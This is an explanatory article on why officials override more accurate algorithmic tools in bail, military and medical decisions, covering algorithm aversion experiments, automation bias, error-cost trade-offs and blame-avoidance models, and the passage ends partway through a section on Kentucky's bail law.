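# Why officials withhold high-stakes decisions from more accurate AI systems

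## What it means to withhold a decision from a machine

Courts, intelligence agencies and armed forces use software that estimates what will happen or recommends what to do. In most high-stakes settings a person still makes the final decision, and sometimes overrides software that appears to be more accurate. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and military researchers have studied why officials do this and whether it makes serious errors less common.

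In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sees each arrested person at a first hearing and chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the person must pay to the court to go free. In an experiment there, the judge was given the output of a risk assessment tool, a formula that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest, in a random half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim figures for 948 of these cases. The judge set cash bail in 70 cases where the tool recommended a signature bond, and granted a signature bond in 162 where it recommended cash bail. Each of these 232 decisions is an override, a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation.

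### The steps from human decision to full automation

The Dane County judge received both predictions and a recommendation. The predictions come from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate, to recommend an action. According to Advancing Pretrial, a website that explains the tool to courts, the scores alone do not recommend release or detention, and each jurisdiction writes its own rules for linking scores to conditions. A judge can therefore trust the predictions and still reject the recommendation, because it contains a policy choice that the judge may disagree with.

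Software can take over less of a decision than this, or a good deal more.

| Step | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| No machine input | Nothing | Weighs the evidence and decides |
| Prediction only | Estimates how likely an outcome is | Works out what the estimate calls for |
| Recommendation | Names an action | Accepts or overrides it |
| Action after consent | Prepares an action and waits | Approves it, or nothing happens |
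| Action unless vetoed | Starts an action after a set time | Stops it in time, or it goes ahead |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | At most watches, and can switch the system off |

Software that only predicts or recommends is a decision-support system, and a person formally makes the decision. Delegation means giving a machine authority to decide, either fully or unless a person intervenes. The same machine may operate under a consent rule, which requires a person's approval before it acts, or a veto rule, which lets it act unless a person objects. Of these two rules, only the veto rule delegates the decision, because the action goes ahead even if the officer is inattentive, whereas a consent rule would block it.

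Scales of this kind come from engineering. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales for AI to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles remotely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) put a ten-level version into its design standard. A chapter of that standard, *Automation* (2003), also advises designers to let automation do no more than suggest a preferred action when a task involves greater uncertainty and risk. This rule withholds decisions based on the uncertainty and risk of the task, and it makes no exception for machines that outperform the operator.

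The newest versions concern AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the user of a highly autonomous agent as an "approver", whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission for a consequential action. At the level above, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper lists disengaged users and meaningless approvals among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. A meaningless approval is an example of nominal control, in which a person has formal authority but lacks the time, information or skill to change the outcome. A system's level therefore shows who has formal authority, but users can have very different amounts of real control over two systems at the same level.

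Institutions such as legislatures and military commands withhold decisions in advance, by setting the step at which a system may operate, while individual judges and officers do so in a single case, by overriding the system. Evidence about institutions is weak evidence about individuals, and vice versa, since a ministry that bans automated sentencing has not necessarily misjudged any particular piece of advice.

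### Four motives for the same override

An override does not reveal its own motive. Take the judge who sets cash bail against a recommendation to release.

The judge may underrate the formula. Algorithm aversion means relying on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, for instance by rejecting correct advice. Researchers first used the term for people who abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, according to *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments. Other researchers have found the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation. Irlenbusch concludes that neither is a fixed trait, since people rely on machines selectively, and that the useful question is whether their reliance matches what the system can do.

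Or the judge may be worried about public blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, people will ask who signed the order, but few will ask about a defendant who stayed in jail and would have caused no trouble. Blame avoidance means choosing the option that exposes the decision-maker to the least blame if things go wrong, even if another option has better expected results. It can also lead an official to follow a machine in order to have something else to blame afterwards. Irlenbusch's survey lists both patterns, as "defensive rejection" and "blame shifting".

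Responsibility retention means keeping the final decision with a person because someone must answer for it, whether or not this improves accuracy. A judge may think a formula is excellent and still refuse to let it decide a case, because the judge believes a court owes the defendant a decision from someone who can explain it and answer for it. Irlenbusch cautions against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, since some of it comes from a principled concern for agency or dignity.

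Finally, the judge may know something that the formula doesn't take into account, or may suspect that the formula fails badly in unusual cases that its average accuracy hides. Human review then provides a safety margin, equal to the expected harm it prevents by stopping machine errors minus the expected harm from the errors it adds.

One person can have more than one of these motives, and they call for different remedies. Better evidence of accuracy ought to sway a judge who underrates the formula, but a judge who believes that a person must answer for the decision can accept that evidence and still refuse to let the formula decide.

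### Right and wrong advice

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on it more than its accuracy warrants, by following wrong advice or missing what the machine does not flag. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give the example of the UK Post Office, which used a faulty accounting system that involved no AI. The system reported false shortfalls, and 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, were wrongly prosecuted. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

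| | The person accepts the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct decision | Needless error; the typical result of algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Machine error goes through; the typical result of automation bias | Correct override; the person stops a machine error |

Kahn and colleagues separate errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The table includes only errors of commission. An officer who misses an incoming aircraft because the screen showed no alert received no advice to accept or reject.

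A single case of following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice proves little about the person who made the decision. Someone who always follows a tool that is right nine times in ten will be wrong about one time in ten, even without any bias. Aversion and automation bias are patterns across many cases, and finding them requires knowing how often the advice was right.

The table also shows how many overrides must be correct for overriding to help. When there are only two options, an override either corrects an error or introduces one. If all errors are equally harmful, the 232 overrides in Dane County did more good than harm only if more than 116 of them corrected bad advice. The number of overrides doesn't show how many were corrections, so an agency that reports a high override rate as proof of careful human oversight has not shown that its decisions are safer.

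### False positives, false negatives and what "more accurate" means

Different errors rarely do equal harm. A positive is a case that has what the decision-maker is looking for, such as a defendant who will offend or an aircraft that is hostile. At a bail hearing, a false positive means setting cash bail for someone who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble, and a false negative means releasing someone without bail who then disappears or offends. For an air-defence crew, a false positive means firing on a friendly or civilian aircraft, and a false negative means letting an attacker through.

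Accuracy, the share of correct answers, does not show this difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model predicting that nobody will reoffend is right more than 95% of the time. That model would fail to identify anyone who does reoffend.

Most tools produce a probability, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as "high risk". Lowering the threshold catches more future offenders but also burdens more harmless people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative, meaning that data alone cannot settle it. The threshold also affects whether people heed the tool. According to the FAA's standard, a system built to minimise misses above all else will raise frequent false alarms, and users will start to ignore it or turn it off.

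Ben-Michael and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. They set the cost of a false negative at 1 and let *c* stand for the cost of a false positive relative to it:

expected loss = (share of false negatives) + *c* × (share of false positives)

Suppose that, per 100 defendants, system A makes 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, while system B makes 4 false negatives and 22 false positives. A is right in 80 cases and B in 74, so A is more accurate. If a needless cash bail is as bad as a wrongful release, *c* is 1 and the losses are 20 for A and 26 for B. If it is only a quarter as bad, *c* is 0.25, the losses are 12.5 and 9.5, and B is the better system. The two tie at *c* = 0.5. An official who prefers the less accurate system may therefore be right about how both systems perform and disagree with others about *c*.

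The two errors also tend to harm different people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses the example of small loans, where *c* again weighs a wrongly refused applicant against a borrower who defaults. A default costs the lender money, while a wrong refusal harms the applicant and never shows up in the data, because a loan that nobody made has no repayment record. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. The same problem arises in court, where missed hearings and new arrests reveal a judge's wrongful releases, but no record can show that a particular jailed defendant would have behaved well.

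### Three questions about a tool

Much confusion about whether officials should defer to machines comes from conflating three claims that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate: that the tool predicts the outcome, that it predicts better than people do, and that people decide better when they have it. They compare testing these claims in order to the trials of a new drug, an analogy they take from Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). Researchers first establish basic safety, then compare the drug with a placebo or the best existing treatment, and only then measure its effect on patients at scale.

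Researchers test whether a tool predicts offending by comparing its scores with what later happened. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers may also check whether the tool is calibrated. If it is, about 10% of the people to whom it assigns a 10% risk will offend.

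A tool that predicts better than chance may still predict worse than a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain the difference in terms of information. The tool uses recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has those facts and others that no database holds; their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. But the judge is also exposed to noise, such as a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms or the effects of a long day. The judge outpredicts the tool if the extra information improves predictions more than the noise worsens them, which can't be determined from the tool's score alone. The comparison is also hard to run because, as D'Amour explains, an analyst can apply an algorithm to thousands of old cases to see what it would have recommended, but cannot have a judge decide an old case afresh.

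Even if a tool predicts more accurately than judges, giving it to them may not improve their decisions. They may disregard it, or they may accept its errors and override its correct answers. There is a parallel in face matching, the task of telling whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people with AI help did not surpass the AI's own accuracy in any of the earlier studies it reviews. Conversely, a tool that predicts worse than a judge overall could still help if it is strong where the judge is weak, provided the judge can tell which cases those are.

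Even a judge who made the best use of a perfect prediction would still have to weigh deterrence and just punishment when sentencing. "More accurate" has no clear meaning for that part of the decision.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, published by the American psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, compared two ways of combining information about a person to predict an outcome: a clinician's judgement and a fixed statistical rule, which may be as simple as adding up points. The distinction didn't depend on how the information was gathered, so the rule could use a clinician's own impressions as inputs. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two methods on outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and parole violation. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better.

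Meehl also gave the standard argument for overriding a formula. If a formula predicts with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician learns that the professor has just broken a leg, the clinician should ignore the formula. Such facts are too rare for any statistical table to include, but a person recognises them at once.

Critics replied that the studies were unfair to clinicians. The psychologist Robert Holt argued in 1958 that they often matched carefully developed formulas against clinicians who had no comparable preparation for predicting the outcome. Defenders of the formulas challenged the broken-leg argument for letting clinicians override them. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in *Science* in 1989 that clinicians who are free to make exceptions make too many, so the unjustified ones outnumber the justified. In 2000 William Grove and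 colleagues pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average. Statistical methods clearly won in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians clearly won in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

Criminal courts inherited the statistical side of this tradition. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk assessment tools still rely on classical statistics of this kind, and that few use machine learning. They also report that the designers of one of the most widely used tools, the Level of Service instrument of the 1990s, presented it as a systematic alternative to clinical assessment. Most studies in the Meehl tradition, however, compared the formula's predictions with the clinician's. Far fewer examined clinicians who could see the formula's answer and overrule it, as the judge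 in Dane County can.

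## The case that refusing better algorithms is a costly mistake

Some psychologists concluded from the studies comparing clinical and statistical prediction that an official who sets aside a formula that makes fewer mistakes than a person exposes people to harm the formula would have prevented. Nobody can identify these people individually, but some are in jail who would have come back to court if released, and others are the victims of defendants whom the formula would have held.

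The loss depends on the number of decisions *N*, the two error rates and the average harm *h* of an error:

extra harm from refusing the machine = *N* × (person's error rate − machine's error rate) × *h*

If a state's judges make 10,000 bail decisions a year and get 20% of them wrong, a tool that gets 15% wrong would prevent 500 wrong decisions a year. If each error does twice the harm, refusing the tool also does twice as much harm, and the tool is still the better choice. On this view, the importance of a decision is a reason to use whichever method errs less, even if that method is a machine. Economists who simulated replacing bail judges with an algorithm estimated large gains of this kind.

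The formula assumes that the machine's errors are no more harmful on average than the person's, and that error rates measured elsewhere hold for the cases being decided. Someone who accepts both assumptions has no accuracy-based reason to refuse the machine, but in experiments many people refuse anyway.

### The experiments that named algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon a better forecaster after watching it make mistakes. In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read short files on real former applicants, with details such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile in which each student had finished among classmates. A statistical model used the same files to predict the same outcome.

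The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. The first group made 15 forecasts and, after each one, saw how far off they and the model had been. The second saw only their own results, the third saw only the model's, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose once whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. The pay was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

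The model was the better choice for every group in all five experiments. People made 15–29% more error than the model in forecasts about students, and 90–97% more in ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model perform were significantly less likely to choose it than those who had not. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both track records, and the model's was more accurate for 610 of them. Even those 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison the difference could have been due to chance. Watching a person make larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

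Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in machines more quickly than in people. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among participants with no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched it make forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts barely changed after they saw their own errors.

The loss of confidence in the model was justified, however. Participants without practice guessed that the model would land within five percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had watched it guessed 28%, which was closer to the 18% or so that the payouts imply. People without practice also greatly overestimated themselves, guessing 37% when the true figure was about 14%. Those who had seen both records still rated the model slightly above themselves on average, at 37% against 32%, yet tended to bet on themselves. They seem to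 have asked whether the model was good, when their pay depended only on whether it was better than they were. A judge who rejects a risk assessment tool because it is often wrong makes the same mistake, unless the judge is wrong less often than the tool.

### Whether refusal grows with the stakes

These choices involved only a few dollars, but people seem to become less willing to use the better forecaster as decisions grow more serious. The aversion may therefore matter outside the laboratory too. *When it really matters* (2026), published in *Economics and Business Letters*, describes an experiment in which participants could use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert. They were less willing to use it when the decision was particularly important. Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues had reported the same pattern in *PLoS ONE* in 2023, from an experiment that varied how serious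 the consequences of an error would be.

In the cost formula, this means that people refuse most often where *h* is largest. It also suggests that experiments on student rankings and airline passengers understate how much officials would resist. But no laboratory can put a stranger's liberty or life at stake, and participants who respond to a description of a grave decision may be expressing what they think a responsible person ought to do. They could be misjudging the machine, or they could believe that important decisions belong to people, and better forecasts would not change that belief.

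### Wrong beliefs, dislike and the wish to keep control

People may refuse a better machine because they underestimate its accuracy, dislike machines as such, or want to decide for themselves. Two tests help tell these causes apart.

| Cause | After convincing proof that the machine is better | When choosing between the machine and another person |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs about accuracy | Uses the machine | Prefers the machine, once informed |
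| Dislike of machines | Still avoids the machine | Prefers the other person |
| Wish to keep control | Still decides personally | Reluctant to hand the decision to either |

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, turns the first two causes into a model. An evaluator sees a piece of work, knows whether a human or an algorithm produced it, and has some imperfect evidence of its quality. The evaluator combines that evidence with a prior belief about how good such sources usually are:

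estimated quality = *w* × (what the evidence indicates) + (1 − *w*) × (prior belief about the source)

The weight *w* ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the evidence becomes more precise. The evaluator approves the work if the estimate exceeds a threshold, and an evaluator who dislikes algorithms sets a higher threshold for them.

Suppose the evidence indicates that an answer's quality is 65 out of 100, and the evaluator expects 70 from economists and 50 from chatbots. If *w*, the weight on the evidence, is 0.5, the evaluator's estimate is 67.5 for an economist's answer and 57.5 for a chatbot's, so with a bar of 60 only the economist's is approved. With better evidence and a *w* of 0.9, the estimates are 65.5 and 63.5, and both pass. Good evidence therefore removes aversion that comes from beliefs about quality. But if the evaluator sets the bar for chatbots at 70, no amount of evidence will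 get an answer of quality 65 approved.

Antoniou then ran an online experiment in which participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some questions had objective answers and others were matters of opinion. Antoniou told participants that either human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers, and participants did not systematically favour the humans. A belief that chatbots are more able could have hidden a dislike of them, but Antoniou found no sign of that. The result is evidence against a general dislike of machines. It is weaker evidence about the wish for control, because marking an answer right or wrong gives no authority to whoever wrote it.

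In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) report two laboratory experiments with real payoffs, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They measured how willing each participant was to delegate decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after being told that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Without the human agent for comparison, their reluctance to delegate to the AI would have looked like algorithm aversion. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that much of what looks like distrust of AI may be a general preference for making one's own decisions.

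That reading fits the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, where choosing the model meant giving up one's own forecasts, but not their fourth. There, 354 new participants chose between the model and the forecasts of a stranger from the first experiment. Neither option gave them control, yet those who had seen the model err still avoided it. People were more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. So a wish for control, or an inflated view of one's own skill, may add to the aversion without explaining all of it. Officials are in the same position as the first group, because they weigh the tool's recommendation against their own judgement.

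Evidence about an algorithm won't correct people's inflated view of their own skill. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than within five. These participants trusted the model as much as others did, but they trusted themselves more and chose the model less often. Officials who seldom learn how their decisions turned out may similarly overestimate their own accuracy.

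Participants rated the model above themselves at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. They thought people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and, when the task was judging students, at detecting exceptions. This last belief matches Meehl's broken-leg argument, and it is true in some cases. These experiments did not test whether people act on it too often.

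Later research casts doubt on a universal aversion to algorithms. Antoniou's literature review describes early studies as consistently finding aversion and later ones as mixed, with several finding none in settings such as investment. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported a preference for algorithmic advice, though not among the national security professionals in the study. The largest recent synthesis is a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, published in *Psychological Bulletin*. It proposes that people favour AI when they believe it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and resist it if either condition fails. Bail and sentencing plausibly fail the second condition, since defendants expect a court to consider them as individuals.

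### Letting people adjust the output

If people refuse algorithms partly to keep control, giving them some control should make them more willing to use one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Their overall forecasts also improved.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with 280 people, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 an hour and averaged 190, and the researchers told everyone that the model was off by 80 on average. Some participants could either use the model's predictions unchanged or decline the model. Others had the same choice, but if they used the model they could adjust each prediction by up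 to 50 bicycles. The rest saw the model's predictions and could change them freely. About half of each group also saw charts of how the model used each piece of information.

People who could make the small adjustment chose the model significantly more often than people who could not. The charts had only a slight effect, which could have been due to chance. This casts some doubt on the common idea that officials would accept algorithms if someone explained how they work.

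Most of the changes participants made to the model's predictions reduced their accuracy. Even so, 68 participants beat the model overall, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Letting people make limited adjustments can therefore encourage those who would otherwise have ignored the model to use it, and can limit the damage from their bad corrections while still allowing some good ones.

This remedy suits decisions about amounts, such as the size of a bail deposit or the length of a sentence, but it is harder to apply to choices between two actions. An air-defence officer deciding whether to fire on an aircraft, for example, can only follow the system's recommendation or reverse it.

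### How wide the accuracy gap can now be

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues left open whether people would still reject an algorithm many times more accurate than they were. They thought the question might not be urgent, because algorithms seldom outperformed people by more than in those experiments. In some fields the gap is now larger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models to work like a panel of doctors. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

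On the hard cases, the physicians who had references were wrong almost four times as often as the AI system. If that difference held in a hospital, refusing to use the system would lead to 47 more wrong diagnoses for every 100 such patients.

The results come from a simulation, which is a reason not to count on them yet. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the simulation. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A second language model holds the full case file and releases each finding only on request. If someone orders a test that the published case never mentions, this model invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of the model's responses and flagged only eight as possibly problematic, so the simulation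 appears to have been well run. But because the invented results fit the case, the diagnostician avoids some of the contradictions and laboratory errors of a real hospital.

The comparison also depends on the resources the physicians had. Reference materials alone raised their score by 14 points, and EconoTimes notes that they worked individually and that the study included no specialist teams. Holt's complaint about the early clinical studies applies here too. The test did not measure treatment or patients' health, or examine physicians working with the system's advice.

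Data from real patients show a smaller gap. In *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, Angelo (2026) reports that researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center compared emergency-room diagnoses by physicians and o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. At triage, the first assessment on arrival, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of 76 cases, and the physicians did so in 55.3%. Both had only written information, without what a doctor learns by looking at the patient. The model was also much older than those behind the Microsoft results, so the smaller gap does not show that current systems would lose their lead in real hospitals.

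### Whether a claimed accuracy figure holds for the case at hand

Critics of the term "algorithm aversion" can argue that participants in experiments had better reason to trust the algorithm than officials may have. Bohlen and colleagues told participants the model's true average error, and Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf told theirs that the agents performed better. Dietvorst and colleagues gave no error rate, but they described the model as the work of "thoughtful analysts" and had built it from data on the same kind of students. None of these participants had reason to suspect that someone was trying to sell them the algorithm. A judge or commander may receive an accuracy figure from a vendor who measured it some years ago, on other people in another place. Irlenbusch observes that users rarely see a system's data, objectives or error structure directly, and he counts a refusal as under-reliance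 only if there was credible evidence that the system performs well. An official who lacks such evidence and rejects an accurate tool loses accuracy but has not reasoned badly.

How sure does an official need to be? Let *p* be the probability that the claimed advantage holds locally, *g* the errors per 100 cases that the tool then prevents, and *b* the errors per 100 that it adds if the claim is false. Following the tool reduces expected errors when

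*p* > *b* / (*g* + *b*)

Suppose the tool promises 5 fewer errors per 100 cases but would add 10 if it had been built for a different population. The official should follow it only if *p* is above two-thirds, and a vendor's claims are weak grounds for that much confidence. With the same *b*, the threshold falls to a little under half for the 12-point gap from the emergency-room records, and to 18% for the 47-point gap from the hard simulated cases. So the objection is strong against tools with a modest lead, such as many risk assessment tools, and it weakens as the lead grows, unless the number of errors a failed tool would add also grows.

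Personal experience is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 90 people compared their own forecasts with a model's for 15 applicants. The sample sizes in the statistical tests imply that for 29 of them, almost a third, the model's forecasts were no more accurate than their own, although the model was more accurate overall. An official who has watched a tool handle 15 cases could easily reach the wrong conclusion about it in good faith. Most officials learn even less, because they see outcomes late or never.

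The objection does not explain all the refusals, though. The other 61 people saw the model win and were still less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it. Participants in the delegation experiments underused agents they knew were better. An agency that doubts a claimed figure can also test it by running the tool silently alongside its staff and comparing the two before anyone relies on it. Microsoft plans a study like this at Beth Israel Deaconess, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. Courts would find this harder because of the selective labels problem.

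A silent trial also measures how accurate the staff are. Officials who ask for local proof of a tool's accuracy seldom have the same proof of their own. They may also overestimate it, as the participants did when they guessed that 37% of their forecasts would be close and about 14% were.

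## The case that officials are protecting themselves from blame

An official can accept that a tool is accurate and still have a personal reason to reject its advice, because a single bad case can end a career even if the tool makes few errors across thousands of cases. On the blame-avoidance account, officials who override an accurate tool may understand it well but are protecting themselves from blame.

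### Why losses bring more blame than gains bring credit

The idea comes from research on politicians. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians mainly want to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and care less about claiming credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to actual or threatened losses than to gains. Politicians who expect this reaction may keep awkward questions off the agenda, look for scapegoats, pass hard choices to someone else or switch to supporting the popular position. In line with this bias, US state governors lose votes when unemployment rises and gain few when it falls. But the bias has limits, since voters seem to reward governments for expanding welfare programmes about as much as they punish them for cuts.

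In *The Blame Game*, Hood finds blame avoidance at every level of government and public services, among bureaucrats as well as politicians. He describes three kinds of strategy. Presentational strategies include winning the argument or changing the subject, agency strategies settle who will be responsible, and policy or operational strategies concern how an organisation does its work.

Officials can use a machine to avoid blame. After a disaster, an official can point to its score. A department can delegate a contentious decision to software before anything goes wrong, or tell its staff to follow the score every time so that no single decision looks like a personal choice. But refusing to use the machine can also protect officials from blame, because nobody can then accuse them of leaving a person's liberty to a computer.

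Which course is safer depends partly on which errors people can see. A bail hearing has four possible results.

| | The defendant would offend or miss court | The defendant would behave well |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge releases** | A visible mistake | Nothing happens, and few people notice |
| **The judge detains** | A correct decision that nobody can confirm | A mistake that nobody can confirm |

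Only a wrong release is likely to embarrass the judge. Needless detentions add up to crowded jails and larger budgets, but those are problems for the legislature more than for any one judge.

### How blame moves the threshold for release

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the worry about blame. An official receives an algorithm's recommendation and also knows some things that the algorithm does not. Any wrong decision counts as a loss, and the official suffers an extra personal penalty if that decision went against the recommendation. There is no extra penalty for an override that turns out well.

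Let *q* be the judge's estimate of the chance that a defendant will offend or miss court, *r* the cost to the judge of a wrong release, and *d* the cost to the judge of a wrong detention. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of *q* × *r*, and detaining the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *d*. Release is the cheaper choice when

*q* < *d* / (*d* + *r*)

Suppose a wrong release is four times as bad for the judge as a wrong detention. The judge then releases anyone whose risk is below 1/5, or 20%. If the algorithm recommends detention, a wrong release looks worse because the judge ignored a warning. If that makes a wrong release twice as bad for the judge as before, the threshold falls to 1/9, or about 11%. The judge now detains a defendant with a 15% risk, whom they would have released without any recommendation.

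McLaughlin and Spiess only add penalties for going against advice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, lowers the penalty for a mistake made by following it. If the algorithm recommended release, the judge can share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed the recommendation. If that lowers the penalty for a wrong release to 2, the threshold rises to about 33%.

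| Recommendation | Cost of a wrong release | Cost of a wrong detention | The judge releases below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 20% risk |
| Detain | 8 | 1 | 11% risk |
| Release | 2 | 1 | 33% risk |

The judge's beliefs about the defendant are the same in all three rows, so better evidence about the algorithm's accuracy would not change this part of the judge's behaviour.

A judge's fear of blame can increase the total harm to society. Suppose that 4 and 1 also measure the actual harm from a wrong release and a needless detention, and that 100 defendants each have a 15% risk of offending or missing court if released. If the judge releases them all, 15 will do so, for a total harm of 60. A judge who fears blame and so counts each wrong release as 8 will detain them all. This prevents those 15 failures but jails 85 people needlessly, for a total harm of 85. That is over 40% more harm,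 even though the judge now has no visible failures.

McLaughlin and Spiess model an official who faces an extra penalty for overriding a recommendation and being wrong. They show that this official follows recommendations too often and wastes private information. If the penalty is large enough, the official overrides only when certain of being right. The paper proves that giving a recommendation can then be worse than giving none.

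Fear of blame need not do much harm, as the paper's simplest example shows. The judge sees one random number between 0 and 1, the algorithm sees another, and the defendant offends if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above one half. If a wrong release counts as a loss of 4 and a wrong detention as a loss of 1, a judge who decides alone can expect a loss of 40 per 100 cases. With the recommendation and no fear of blame, the expected loss is 20. It rises to about 20.5 if the judge treats a wrong release against the algorithm's advice as twice as bad. Fear adds little to the loss here because the recommendation is so informative. The distortion matters more when the algorithm adds little to what the judge already knows.

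One proposed remedy is for the software to recommend less often the option that officials are afraid to reject. Another is for it to make no recommendation in close cases. In the model, a well-designed system of this kind does at least as well as either the official or the algorithm alone, provided that officials face no extra blame when it makes no recommendation.

The model fits other jobs too. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued, and that a manager who turns down a good applicant never sees that person's work. But they also show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than gains, can produce the same behaviour. People may compare a bad result with what they would have had if they had followed the advice, and regret the difference. A judge who felt this way would be reluctant to override the advice even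 if nobody else ever found out, so this reluctance alone does not prove a fear of blame.

### What happened when Kentucky recommended release

A change in Kentucky law let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court employee would phone a judge, describe the defendant and the alleged offence, and receive a decision within minutes. The employee could also report a risk level from a checklist that added up points for matters such as pending cases and earlier missed hearings. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge was not told the total.

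In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge who disagreed with a recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk."

To follow the recommendation, judges would have had to grant release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, much more often. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law judges had granted lenient bail in only 32% of all cases. The legislature recommended it for scores below 14. To match judges' existing practice, it would have had to recommend it only for scores below 4. The checklist could not determine where to set that cutoff.

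Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using two research designs. The difference-in-differences design compares the change in low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with the change in high-risk cases, which did not. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points in the low- and moderate-risk cases, from a base of 31%. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases, as there should have been if something else had made judges more lenient that summer.

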